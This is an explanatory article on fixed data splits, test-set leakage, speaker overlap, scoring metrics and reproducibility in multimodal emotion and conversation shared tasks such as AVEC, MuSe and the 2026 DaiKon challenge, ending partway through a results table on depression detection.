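# Fixed Data Splits in Multimodal Shared Tasks: Leakage and Reproducibility

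## What a shared task is, and what its splits, hidden labels and baselines are for

A shared task, also called a challenge, is a public competition in which many teams train systems on the same data and submit predictions for test data whose correct answers the organisers keep hidden. The organisers score every entry with the same measure and publish the results. The format is common in research that trains systems on recordings of people, for instance to recognise emotion in a voice or to estimate from an interview how depressed someone is. Many of these tasks are multimodal, meaning they involve more than one kind of signal, or modality, such as sound, video, text or a physiological measurement like heart rate.

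Researchers who study emotion in speech adopted the shared-task format because they could not compare their results. In *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*, Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009) complained that most laboratories split their recordings at random and published a score without documenting the split. Two groups could get different scores on the same collection and not know whether the method or the split caused the difference. A random split could also put one person's voice in both the training and the test data. Schuller, Steidl and Batliner therefore published a single fixed split and required every team to use it.

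The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge used 18,216 short pieces of speech from German children playing with Sony's robot dog Aibo, with children from one school for training and children from another for testing. *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first speech emotion challenge, and its successor series, ComParE, ran for another 14 years. The Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC) added video, and its 2011 edition divided 24 recordings of conversations into three parts of eight (Schuller, Valstar and colleagues, 2011, *AVEC 2011*). The ninth edition, in 2019, set tasks on mood, depression and emotion across cultures (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019, *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*). The MuSe series on multimodal sentiment analysis ran from 2020 to 2024, and its second edition offered heart, breathing and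 skin-conductance signals alongside sound, video and text (Stappen, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The MuSe 2021 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge*). The MER series on multimodal emotion recognition began in 2023 with a fixed list of basic emotions. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a move since then towards open vocabularies and written descriptions of emotion, and one of the four tracks in 2026 concerns the feelings of the listener rather than the speaker.

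### The DaiKon challenge of 2026

The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations Challenge, or DaiKon, is a recent and fairly typical shared task. "Dyadic" means between two people, and ACII is a conference on affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. Hume AI, a New York company that works on voice and emotion, supplied the data. According to *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird et al., 2026), the company's platform checked each participant's microphone and fluency, paired people from similar regions, and let them talk for as long as they liked, with prompts such as a question about their last vacation. The release holds 945 conversations totaling 743.4 hours, an average of about 47 minutes each, nearly all in German, English, Spanish, Dutch or Polish.

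The split divides the dataset into 661 conversations for training, 142 for validation and 142 for testing, or roughly 70, 15 and 15 per cent. The organisers also balanced the parts by language, so that English accounts for 50 per cent of the training conversations and 55 per cent of the test ones. Each conversation is entirely in one part. The organisers list 1,890 participants, exactly two per conversation, so it is unclear from this total whether anyone took part twice.

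Teams could enter any of three tasks:

- Influence: estimate how strongly one speaker expresses each of ten emotions, among them anger, boredom and joy, in each segment of speech, given the conversation around it.
- Turn-Taking: predict who speaks next, and how many seconds will pass before that speech begins.
- Rapport: rate how well the two people are getting on, window by window, through the whole conversation.

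A label is the correct answer that a prediction has to match. In DaiKon, the labels came from software. An internal Hume AI model scored the emotions, and speech-detection software supplied the turn-taking labels. Human ratings of rapport are expensive at this scale, so the organisers gave a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the transcript of each 30-second window and a summary of how the voices sounded, asked for a score between 0 and 1, and smoothed the results. However carefully the data are split, a high score on Influence or Rapport therefore means close agreement with another model, and it is evidence about human feeling only as far as that model is right.

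Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues (2026) give the timetable on the challenge's web page, *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge*. The training and validation data came out on 6 April with the baselines, and the baseline paper was due on 20 April. The organisers scheduled the test set for 20 May and asked for predictions by email no later than 25 May. Papers describing the systems were due on 30 May, ahead of a conference in Mexico from 7 to 10 September. A team therefore had more than six weeks to build a system and about five days to run it on the test recordings. Those recordings last 120.2 hours, or about five days of continuous listening. A determined team could still divide up the recordings and label some of them by hand, but the short window makes this less attractive.

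### What a team may do with each part

A team may use the training part more or less as it likes. The model learns from this data, so the team can fit to it, listen to it and rebalance it. But the team cannot offer the score on it as evidence, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can memorise the training answers and score very well without learning anything that carries over to new people.

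The validation set, which some papers call the development set, is used to make decisions about training, such as when to stop. A model usually passes over the training data many times, and at some point it stops learning general patterns and starts memorising. The training score keeps improving through this change, so detecting it takes a score on separate data. The DaiKon organisers stopped training their own systems once the validation score had failed to improve for five checks in a row, and they used the same data to choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). After making these decisions, some people add the validation data to the training data for a last run, as the AVEC 2011 organisers did for their own systems.

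Every decision of this kind makes the validation score slightly too high. The best of fifty settings is partly better and partly just lucky on those 142 conversations. The third part, the test set, is therefore used only for the score that the team reports. Choosing a model, a setting or a training checkpoint because it does well on the test data is an error called selection on the test set. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did this on purpose when they returned to the 2009 data. They trained five models with 18 combinations of settings each, 90 runs per task, and kept whichever did best on the official test part. They call this bad practice, but wanted to see how far modern methods would get under the most generous conditions. On the two-class task, their best run scored 0.717, against 0.703 for the 2009 winners, who had been allowed 25 attempts.

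If the test answers were public, the rule against selecting on the test set would depend on every team following it and noticing its own slips, which is probably the harder part. Someone who checks the test score after each experiment and continues with whatever seems promising has selected on the test set without deciding to. Organisers therefore withhold the labels and do the scoring themselves, which also stops teams from computing the metric in their own way or leaving out awkward recordings. Each returned score still reveals something about the test set, so many organisers also cap the number of attempts.

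### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the model or the people building it get information about the test set that they would not have in real use. Choosing models or settings by their test scores is one form. Hiding the test labels does little to prevent the other forms, because the information comes from the recordings themselves.

Speaker overlap means that the same person appears in both the training and the test data. A model can then learn that a particular voice is usually angry and score well on the test recordings without learning what anger sounds like. A speaker-independent split prevents this by keeping each person in one part only. Session overlap means that the training and test data contain pieces of the same recording session. In DaiKon's Rapport task, 30-second windows start every 15 seconds, so each window shares half its audio with the next. If the organisers had assigned windows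 at random instead of keeping conversations whole, many test windows would have had a neighbour in the training data with half the same audio and, because of the smoothing, a very similar label.

Information about the test set is leakage only if it would be missing in real use. In one AVEC 2019 task, systems had to predict how people rated their mood after telling a personal story. Ringeval and colleagues released the mood ratings from before the storytelling, including those for the test people, because they reasoned that a therapist would always ask how someone feels at the start of a session. A deployed system would have these ratings too, so releasing them is not leakage. One step in the 2009 baseline is harder to classify. Its builders rescaled the sound measurements of the whole test set together to cancel out the acoustics of the second school. They used no labels, but a system that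 hears one child at a time would not have the average of a whole school. Whether the step counts as leakage depends on the intended use.

### How the organisers turn predictions into a score

Turn-Taking asks for a choice between two outcomes, and the obvious measure, the share of correct answers, can mislead. In the 2009 test data, 5,792 of 8,257 pieces of speech were not negative in emotion. A program that always answers "not negative" is right 70 per cent of the time and has recognised nothing. Macro-F1 deals with this by scoring each class separately and then averaging:

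$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

Here $TP_k$ counts the items of class $k$ that the system labelled correctly, $FP_k$ the items it wrongly put in that class, and $FN_k$ the items of that class it missed. $K$ is the number of classes. The lazy program has an F1 of 0.82 for the common class and 0 for the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

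For the time until the next speech, the organisers use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction, $y_i$ the correct value and $n$ the number of items. Lower is better, and the result is in ordinary units, in this case seconds. MAE needs a point of comparison, though. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), in *AVEC 2016*, report that someone who gave every person the average depression score would be off by 4.74 points on a 24-point questionnaire, over the training and development data. Their own audio, video and combined systems were off by between 5.36 and 5.88 points on the development data. An error of about five and a half points sounds respectable until one learns that a constant does better.

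Influence and Rapport use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). The definition that Valstar and colleagues give amounts to the Pearson correlation, written $\rho$, multiplied by a factor that is never larger than 1:

$$\text{CCC} = \rho \cdot \frac{2\,s_x s_y}{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the predictions and the correct values, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation. It ignores whether the predictions have the right average or vary by the right amount. CCC penalizes errors in both, and equals 1 only if the predictions match the correct values exactly.

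Suppose the correct rapport scores for three windows are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two systems make these predictions:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Pearson | CCC | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | | |
| System A, too high | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| System B, too timid | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both systems correlate perfectly with the truth. For system A, the variance of each series is 0.0267 and the averages differ by 0.4, so the CCC is 0.0533 / (0.0533 + 0.16) = 0.25. System B has the right average, but its predictions barely vary, so its CCC is even lower. MAE ranks B above A, so the choice of metric can decide which system wins. Pearson correlation and CCC also differ in practice, at 0.50 and 0.40 for the organisers' best Influence system.

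A formula does not fully specify how to compute a score, either. On the challenge page, Tzirakis and colleagues ask for the Rapport CCC averaged across conversations, while their baseline paper mentions only the correlation between predicted and reference values. Pooling the windows of all conversations first also rewards a system for predicting which pairs got on well overall, and generally gives a different number.

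### What a released baseline adds

A baseline is a simple system that the organisers publish with its scores as a point of comparison. A CCC of 0.45 on Influence is hard to judge on its own, but next to a baseline of 0.40 it looks like a modest gain. The baseline's code also shows newcomers how to load the data and gives small teams something to build on.

Comparison with a baseline can still be useful many years later. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ran 43 models from 15 years of research on the 2009 test set, each with the same fixed settings, and most scored close to or below the original baseline. They could find this out only because the 2009 organisers had fixed the split and published a score on it. Even so, few studies in the intervening years had used exactly that split, so publishing a split does not guarantee that people will use it.

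Training also involves chance, for instance in a model's starting values. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and different seeds give somewhat different scores. The DaiKon organisers fixed theirs at 42. This helps others rerun the system, but a single run is not enough to tell how much the score varies between seeds. Lian and colleagues ran each of their MER 2026 baselines for the listener track several times and reported the average score and standard deviation. Their strongest system scored 58.88 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, so a lead of 0.2 points over it would be weak evidence that a rival system is better.

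Many organisers also want to see the entries' code. *MuSe 2020* (2020) required teams to upload their source code to appear on the public leaderboard, and the organisers re-evaluated the best system in each task. Reproducing a result means getting the reported score again from the same data and code, while replicating it means reaching the same finding with new data or a new implementation. For example, running the DaiKon code and getting 0.40 on Influence reproduces the baseline, whereas recording new conversations and again finding that sound predicts rapport better than video replicates a finding. The difference matters most when a split leaks, because rerunning the same code on the same data repeats the leak and gives the same inflated score.

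## Drawing the split: which recordings must stay together

An organiser can prevent speaker and session overlap by dealing out whole groups of recordings instead of single clips. The work has five steps:

1. List every variable that ties recordings together.
2. Choose the grouping unit, which is the thing whose recordings must all go into the same part of the split, by asking what kind of new case the score should describe.
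3. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test.
4. Balance labels, language and gender across the parts, as far as the groups allow.
5. Check that the test set is large enough, counted in groups as well as in clips.

### What ties recordings together

Clips from recorded interviews can be linked by the person interviewed, the interviewer, the session or the site. A shared script or equipment can also link clips of people who never met. Processing creates further links, for instance between windows that overlap in time, or between a clip and a copy of it with added noise.

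The list is only as reliable as its identifiers. *Seamless Interaction* (2025) describes a dataset of the same name from Meta, with more than 4,000 hours of two-person conversation. In rare cases, its builders found two people with one identifier, or one person with two, and corrected these errors. Giving two people one identifier does little harm, because it only keeps together groups that could have been separated. Giving one person two identifiers is a bigger problem, because that person can end up in both the training and the test data unnoticed.

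Each person also needs the same identifier across the whole dataset. Seamless Interaction has a Naturalistic collection, in which ordinary people talk about given topics, and an Improvised one, in which people with acting experience play roles. The builders separated people within each collection. But the participant counts across all the parts add up to 4,498, while the dataset seems to contain about 4,350 people, since 2,260 of them, or 52 per cent, filled in a personality questionnaire. Probably more than a hundred people took part in both collections, so a team that trains on one and tests on the other should compare the identifiers first.

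### Choosing the grouping unit

The right grouping unit depends on how people will use the system. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) discusses medical predictions from phones and wearable sensors. If a system will diagnose new patients, its test patients must be absent from the training data. If it will follow one known patient over time, researchers can train it on that patient's earlier recordings and test it on the later ones. If it will be used at another clinic, researchers should hold out whole clinics.

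| What the score should describe | What stays together | What the model may already know |
|---|---|---|
| A new person | All recordings of a person | The site and the equipment |
| A later session with a known person | All recordings of a session | The person's voice, face and habits |
| A new site | All recordings from a site, and so all its people | Nothing about the site or its people |

The 2009 emotion challenge held out a site by using one school for training and another for testing. Because it had only two schools, its scores measure transfer to one particular school and are weak evidence about transfer to schools in general.

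Two recent studies split the Seamless Interaction recordings by different units. *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection* (2026) uses about 400 hours and keeps each conversation in one part of the split, but the pairs in its test set also occur in training, as the paper states. *Dyship* (2026) uses the official split, in which no participant appears in more than one part. Its task is to infer from the sound of a conversation whether two people are strangers, friends, siblings and so on. That relationship is the same in all of a pair's conversations, so a model that recognised the pair could recall the relationship from training. Recognising the pair would help less with turn-taking, which changes from moment to moment, although a person's habit of pausing for a long time would still carry over. The looser split is defensible for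 turn-taking if readers understand that the scores measure performance on new conversations between people the model has already heard.

Some researchers criticise the advice to split by person. The dispute concerns cross-validation, in which a researcher divides the data into several folds and tests on each in turn after training on the others. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little accepts that models can recognise people instead of illnesses but denies that splitting by person fixes this. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the ill ones, a model can do well by detecting age, whether or not the data are split by person. Little also points out that people differ so much that the held-out ones may not resemble the training ones. The model then never sees some of the patterns it needs, and the score is too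 low.

This second objection matters less when a dataset includes more people. With several hundred, the others will cover most of what any one person does. With ten, the objection is serious, although the model would have the same problem with a real user who wasn't in its training data. Varoquaux, in the same exchange, agrees with Saeb that a method meant for new patients needs a test on new patients. Little suggests trying both kinds of split and looking into any unexpected difference between the scores.

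A very small dataset may have no good split. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a study that recorded six people making rescue gestures and drew 10 per cent of the data at random for testing. Each person made up about 17 per cent of the group, so no 10 per cent test set could have consisted of unseen people. The researchers could have held out one person at a time and averaged the six scores. Varoquaux advises against such tiny test sets because each gives a poor measure of the error, and recommends repeatedly holding out 10 to 20 per cent of the data.

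### When overlap is intended

Sometimes organisers deliberately give teams data from people in the test set. *The MuSe 2023 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* (Christ, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) describes one such task, MuSe-Personalisation, for systems that adapt to an individual user. The recordings show 69 people giving a five-minute speech in a mock job interview designed to cause stress. Systems must predict, moment by moment, how agitated and how positive each person is.

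The organisers first used a speaker-independent split of 41 people for training, 14 for validation and 14 for testing. They then released the labels for the first 60 seconds of each test person's video as extra training data, and those for the next 60 seconds as extra validation data. The labels for the rest of the test videos, about 47 minutes in all or a little over three minutes per person, stayed hidden.

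This is not leakage, because a real product could ask each new user for two minutes of labelled speech. But the score only measures performance on the later minutes of the same speech, in the same room and probably in much the same mood. Testing whether the adaptation would still help a week later would take a second session with each person. The organisers divided people the same way in 2021 and 2022, without releasing any test labels. But scores from those years are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because the 2023 test set leaves out the first two minutes of every speech.

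The 2026 edition of MultiMediate, a challenge series on behaviour in conversations, includes a dataset of group discussions, while much of the training data consists of two-person conversations. Teams may use the labelled validation set of the group discussions to adapt their systems to the new setting.

### Conversations between two people

A recording of a conversation has two speakers, which makes it harder to keep each speaker on one side of the split. The recordings can be drawn as a network in which each speaker is a node and each conversation is a link. Suppose that A talked with B, B with C, C with D, E with F, and G with H. A split by conversation can put AB in training and BC in test, so B appears in both. Moving BC to training brings in C, who also talked with D, so CD has to move as well.

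The conversations AB, BC and CD link speakers A, B, C and D into a connected component, a set of people linked to each other, directly or through others, and to nobody outside. The other two components in this network are EF and GH. An organiser can put different components into different parts without losing any recordings, but cannot divide a component without either losing a conversation or having a speaker on both sides. An organiser can find a component by starting with any speaker, adding everyone that speaker talked to, then everyone those people talked to, and so on until nobody new turns up. The procedure then repeats from a speaker who is not yet in any component.

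Now suppose that D also talked with E. This one conversation merges two components, and five of the six conversations are now in a single block. The organiser can choose between three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Training | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out fewer people | AB, BC, CD, DE, EF | GH | Only two test people |
| Drop a conversation | AB, BC, CD | EF, GH | DE is lost |
| Score DE separately | AB, BC, CD | EF, GH, with DE apart | The model has heard D, so DE needs its own score |

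Dropping DE looks best here, since it doubles the number of test people and loses only one conversation. The choice is harder in a large network, because one block can contain nearly everybody. If organisers pair people at random and everyone has either one partner or three, a giant component forms once more than a quarter of the people have three. Organisers who are still planning their recordings can avoid the problem by dividing people into pools and pairing them only within their own pool.

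Seamless Interaction allowed ordinary participants up to 10 sessions each and actors up to 30. The paper says that splitting by participant therefore amounts to splitting by "clique", its word for a group of people linked by shared sessions. The Naturalistic collection has 3,243 people in the training part, 83 in validation, 109 in the public test set and 52 in a private test set. The public test set makes up 1.6 per cent of the hours. The paper does not explain why the held-out parts are so small, but a giant component, meaning one linked group that contains most of the participants, would force this kind of outcome.

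Assigning people to parts without regard to their partners wastes a lot of data. If an organiser sends 80 per cent of speakers to training and 10 per cent to each of the other parts, and partners are random, both speakers of a conversation are in the test part only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). About a third of all conversations have speakers in two different parts, and the organiser has to drop them. Gedeon and Mihajlik (2025) ran into this problem in *LibriConvo*, where they assembled 1,496 artificial conversations from recordings of 830 people reading books aloud. They first gathered the speakers into groups and then assigned the groups at random. The test part received 123 speakers (15 per cent) and 160 conversations (11 per cent).

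*Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) prepares 1,656 video calls for research on speech recognition that also uses lip movements. It simplifies the split by reserving for testing the 701 people who appeared in only one call, so no test speaker can appear in another call. But everyone in the other sets took part in more than one call, so the test may measure transfer to a slightly different kind of person. The validation set is separated less strictly, with 33 of its 44 speakers also appearing in training. This favors settings that work well for familiar voices when a team chooses among them, although the test set contains only unfamiliar voices.

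Biologists who predict which proteins bind to each other have the same difficulty, since their examples are also pairs. *SPRINT* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether the training data include both members, one or neither. Nearly all the earlier test sets they examined were close to the type with both members known. In a large database of human protein pairs, only 19.2 per cent were of that type, while 49.2 per cent had one known member and 31.6 per cent had none. *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that typical scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, when researchers held out whole proteins instead of pairs. A shared task on conversations could sort its test pairs in the same way and publish three scores, so that teams could see how much their performance depends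 on having the speakers in the training data.

Tzirakis and colleagues kept each DaiKon conversation within one partition. The published totals don't show whether anyone took part in more than one conversation. If nobody did, each conversation is its own component and the split also separates the speakers. If some did, the same speaker may appear in more than one partition.

### Balancing the parts

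Once the groups are fixed, the organiser tries to give each part a similar mix of labels, languages and genders. A simple method is to generate several thousand random assignments of groups, discard those that are too uneven, and pick one of the rest at random. The organiser should decide what counts as too uneven before training any model, because choosing the split on which a favoured system does well would bias every later comparison.

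Balancing the parts works well when there are many groups. In DaiKon, women make up 40 per cent of the training participants, 43 per cent of the validation participants and 40 per cent of the test participants. With few groups, there are few ways to divide them. The humour task in MuSe 2023 used press conferences by football coaches, with 7 German-league coaches in training, 3 in validation and 6 English-league coaches in the test set. The share of two-second segments containing humour is 4.38, 2.81 and 6.17 per cent respectively. Organisers can't even out these shares by swapping individual clips between parts, because each coach's clips must stay together.

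A rule for choosing test speakers can also upset the gender balance between the training and test sets. Jain and colleagues used software to estimate their speakers' gender from the video, and found 47 per cent women in the training set and 57 per cent in the test set of people who came once.

Some organisers deliberately make the training and test sets differ. MultiMediate has a test set in Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish, none of which occur in the matching training set, because the organisers want to test how well systems transfer to new languages.

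### How large the test set has to be

A score from a finite test set is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the score that an unlimited supply of similar clips would give. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent clips it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent on a test set of 714 clips has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if the clips are independent. If the 714 clips come from 38 speakers, they are not independent, because a system that misreads one clip of a person with a flat voice will probably misread that person's other clips too.

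The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures this. It is 0 if success on one clip gives no information about success on another clip of the same speaker, and 1 if the system gets either all of a speaker's clips right or none of them. With $m$ clips per speaker, each clip has $m-1$ companions, and each companion adds $\rho$ times the variance of a single clip to the variance of the total. The variance of the score therefore grows by a factor known as the design effect:

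$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is 714/38, or about 18.8. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 9.9 and the 714 clips give about as much information as 72 independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.8 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 49 to 71 per cent. The next table shows an organiser's options for dealing with this.

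| Test set | Clips | Speakers | Effective size | Standard error at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 714 | 38 | 72 | 5.8 points |
| Twice the clips from the same speakers | 1,428 | 38 | 74 | 5.7 points |
| The same number of clips from twice the speakers | 714 | 76 | 137 | 4.2 points |

Recording the same 38 speakers for longer adds little, because the effective size cannot exceed 38/0.5, or 76, however many clips each one supplies. Adding speakers helps a great deal, even if the total number of clips to label stays the same. In a dataset of conversations with returning speakers, the groups to count may be connected components, which will be fewer than the speakers.

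A $\rho$ of 0.5 does occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied language model tests in which several questions belong together. One of them, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the groups. For two other tests, allowing for the groups multiplied the standard error by 1.88 and 1.10. Solving the design effect for $\rho$ gives roughly 0.5 for DROP and about 0.3 and 0.1 for the others. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of items, which shared tasks could easily do.

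The value can approach 1 where the label belongs to the person or the pair. The test set in *Dyship* contains 28,220 utterances from 103 speakers in 55 pairs. Since each pair has one relationship, the test set's effective size is closer to 55 than to 28,220. About 5 per cent of the conversations in the dataset are between relatives. If the same share holds for the test pairs, about three are relatives, and a score on recognising families depends on those three. MultiMediate's test set in new languages has only 12 sessions, two of them in Arabic, yet it counts for a sixth of a team's overall result.

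The formula applies to accuracy and other plain averages. CCC and macro-F1 are not averages over clips, so an organiser can instead draw whole speakers at random with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this a thousand times and report the spread of the scores.

Comparing two systems is easier than pinning down the score of one, because both run on the same easy and difficult speakers. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

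$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two systems' scores. If both have a standard error of 5.8 points and $r$ is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 2.6. A lead of two points would still not mean much.

### One fixed split or many

Even a careful split is only one of many that the same rules allow, and another might rank the systems differently. Krymolowski, in *Using the Distribution of Performance for Studying Statistical NLP Systems and Corpora*, argued that researchers should resample the training data and report the distribution of scores, because a result from one split contains sampling noise.

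Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested how much the choice of split matters. They collected nine programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, each reported as the best of its time on the same standard split of Wall Street Journal articles. On that split, the six that still ran came close to their published accuracies and kept their published ranking, and every difference between them was statistically significant. On twenty random splits of the same articles, most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over an older program, LAPOS, was significant on only one. On a relabelled version of the articles, the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on fourteen of the twenty splits.

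Gorman and Bedrick suspect that years of work on one split led researchers to unintentionally fit its peculiarities, and that journals made this worse by publishing mainly improvements. They recommend testing on random splits in addition to the standard one.

Their random splits shuffled sentences, so sentences from one article could land on both sides of the split, and scores rose slightly. They give the example of "asbestos", which occurs fifteen times in a single training article of the standard split and once in the test set. Shuffling sentences spreads such words evenly, which creates the same problem as having one recording session on both sides. An organiser who wants repeated splits of recordings therefore has to shuffle speakers or components.

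In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) agree that standard splits mislead but argue that the proposed random splits do too, because training and test data still come from the same collection. On seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on newly collected text of the same kind. In one task, spotting two swapped words in a sentence, the system made 81 per cent fewer errors than guessing on random splits but only 45 per cent fewer on new text. In the word-labelling task, removing one component of the program lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on new text from 0.927 to 0.930, so choosing by the random-split score would have meant keeping the version that did worse on new text.

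They recommend using several independent test sets. If those are too expensive, they suggest making the split deliberately difficult, for instance by testing only on sentences longer than any in training. Even these splits overestimated performance on new text in more than half of the tasks.

Meanwhile, Szymański and Gorman had proposed a more elaborate analysis with cross-validation, and wrote that their estimates hold only if the data are a representative sample of a coherent population. Søgaard and colleagues answered that their own results show that this assumption is far from true. Speech researchers have not settled the matter either. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a 2023 speech recognition study by Liu and colleagues, which found that random splits give a fuller picture of a system's ability than deliberately difficult ones. *On Challenges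 in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, concludes that there is no one right split and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Gorman and Bedrick ask whether one system really beats another on data of a given kind, while Søgaard and colleagues ask what score to expect on new data. For recordings of people, the two proposals are fairly compatible. Holding out whole speakers or sites already makes the test harder in a realistic way, and repeating the split with different held-out speakers shows how stable the ranking of systems is.

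However, a shared task cannot simply switch to repeated splits. If every recording takes a turn in the test set, teams need the labels of every recording for training, so no test labels can stay hidden. The organisers could run all the training themselves, but this takes a lot of computing. Gorman and Bedrick needed substantial computing resources just to retrain one of their six programs twenty times. With repeated splits, new systems also could not be compared with older ones as they can on a fixed split.

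Reusing a fixed test set increases the risk of overfitting to it. MuSe used the same 14 test people for its stress recordings in 2021, 2022 and 2023, so teams had more information with each edition about what works on those 14. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) argues that neural networks have changed how researchers use the standard splits. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* cites this work for the danger of overfitting through repeated use of validation sets as well as test sets.

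MultiMediate's 2026 edition comes close to what Søgaard and colleagues ask for, with five fixed test sets that cover different languages, ages and situations. Teams can run further tests themselves on the labelled data. DaiKon's training and validation parts, for example, together hold 803 conversations, enough for five folds of about 160. A team that suspects returning speakers would first have to group the conversations by component. Teams can then train their system and the baseline on each set of four folds, test both on the fifth, and submit predictions for the official test set as usual. If a system beats the baseline in all five folds, its lead on the hidden test set is probably not due to which 142 conversations the organisers happened to hold out.

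## What speaker overlap does to scores

Several research teams have scored the same system with and without the test speakers in its training data. Overlap usually raises the score by two to forty percentage points. The gain depends largely on how closely the label correlates with speaker identity and how far training can adapt the model to individual speakers.

### How a voice gives away the label

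A dataset for detecting depression from speech might include one interview and one questionnaire per participant, with the questionnaire total deciding whether the person is labeled depressed. Training needs many examples, so the researchers cut each interview into short clips and give every clip the person's label. A few hundred people then yield several thousand clips, but the dataset still has only a few hundred questionnaire results.

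The researchers then pass the clips through a pretrained encoder, a large network that has learned from a great deal of speech to turn a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding reflects the voice as well as the words, so two clips of one person tend to have similar embeddings even when the person is talking about different things. Face encoders preserve appearance in much the same way.

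Finally, the researchers train a classifier to predict labels from embeddings. If the clips of participant 17 lie close together and all have the label "depressed", the classifier can reduce its training error by assigning that neighbourhood to "depressed", without learning anything about how depressed people speak. It then labels participant 17's clips in the test data correctly because they land in the same neighbourhood. A new patient's clips land somewhere else, and the score drops.

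Speaker overlap raises scores more on some datasets than on others. A lookup table could label each test clip with its speaker's most frequent label in the training data. If each person gives one interview, each interview has one label, and clips from every interview appear in both training and test data, the table is always right. If the emotions are acted and every actor performs every emotion, the table does hardly better than guessing. Overlap still raises scores on acted emotions, because a model can learn how a particular person looks and sounds when angry.

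### An experiment on 189 interviews

In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how speaker overlap affects scores on DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews with 189 people. The 56 people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire, count as depressed. Each person gave one interview lasting 5 to 20 minutes. The researchers removed the interviewer's speech and joined every five consecutive participant utterances into one clip, producing 6,545 clips.

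Simply comparing a random split with a speaker-independent one would change the test clips, and perhaps the amount of training data, along with the overlap. Yeh and colleagues kept both fixed:

1. They drew 38 people at random, with 1,428 clips between them, and set aside the other 151 people, with 5,117 clips.
2. They divided the clips of each of the 38 people in half. One half, 714 clips in all, became the test set for every system.
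3. Training set A consists of the 5,117 clips from the 151 other people, so it contains nobody from the test set.
4. Training set B also has 5,117 clips, but 714 of them are the remaining halves of the 38 interviews. They replace 714 randomly chosen clips from the other people.

The team tried three designs. The first puts a single-layer classifier on top of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used pretrained speech encoder. The second combines XLS-R, a multilingual relative of Wav2Vec 2.0, with a standard list of hand-designed sound measurements. The third, SLS, uses a weighted sum of all the layers of Wav2Vec 2.0 instead of only the last. The team ran each design with the encoder's weights frozen and with them fine-tuned to the task, and also with and without an adversarial component meant to suppress the speaker's identity.

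The table gives the results in per cent. The last column shows how often the system correctly named the speaker of a test clip after training with overlap. Guessing among the 38 speakers would be right 2.63 per cent of the time.

| System | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | 54.06 | 76.75 | 95.94 |
| Wav2Vec, frozen, adversarial | 57.59 | 75.85 | 93.78 |
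| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | 58.74 | 97.65 | 90.95 |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned, adversarial | 62.36 | 94.78 | 67.25 |
| XLS-R, frozen | 57.28 | 62.32 | 8.26 |
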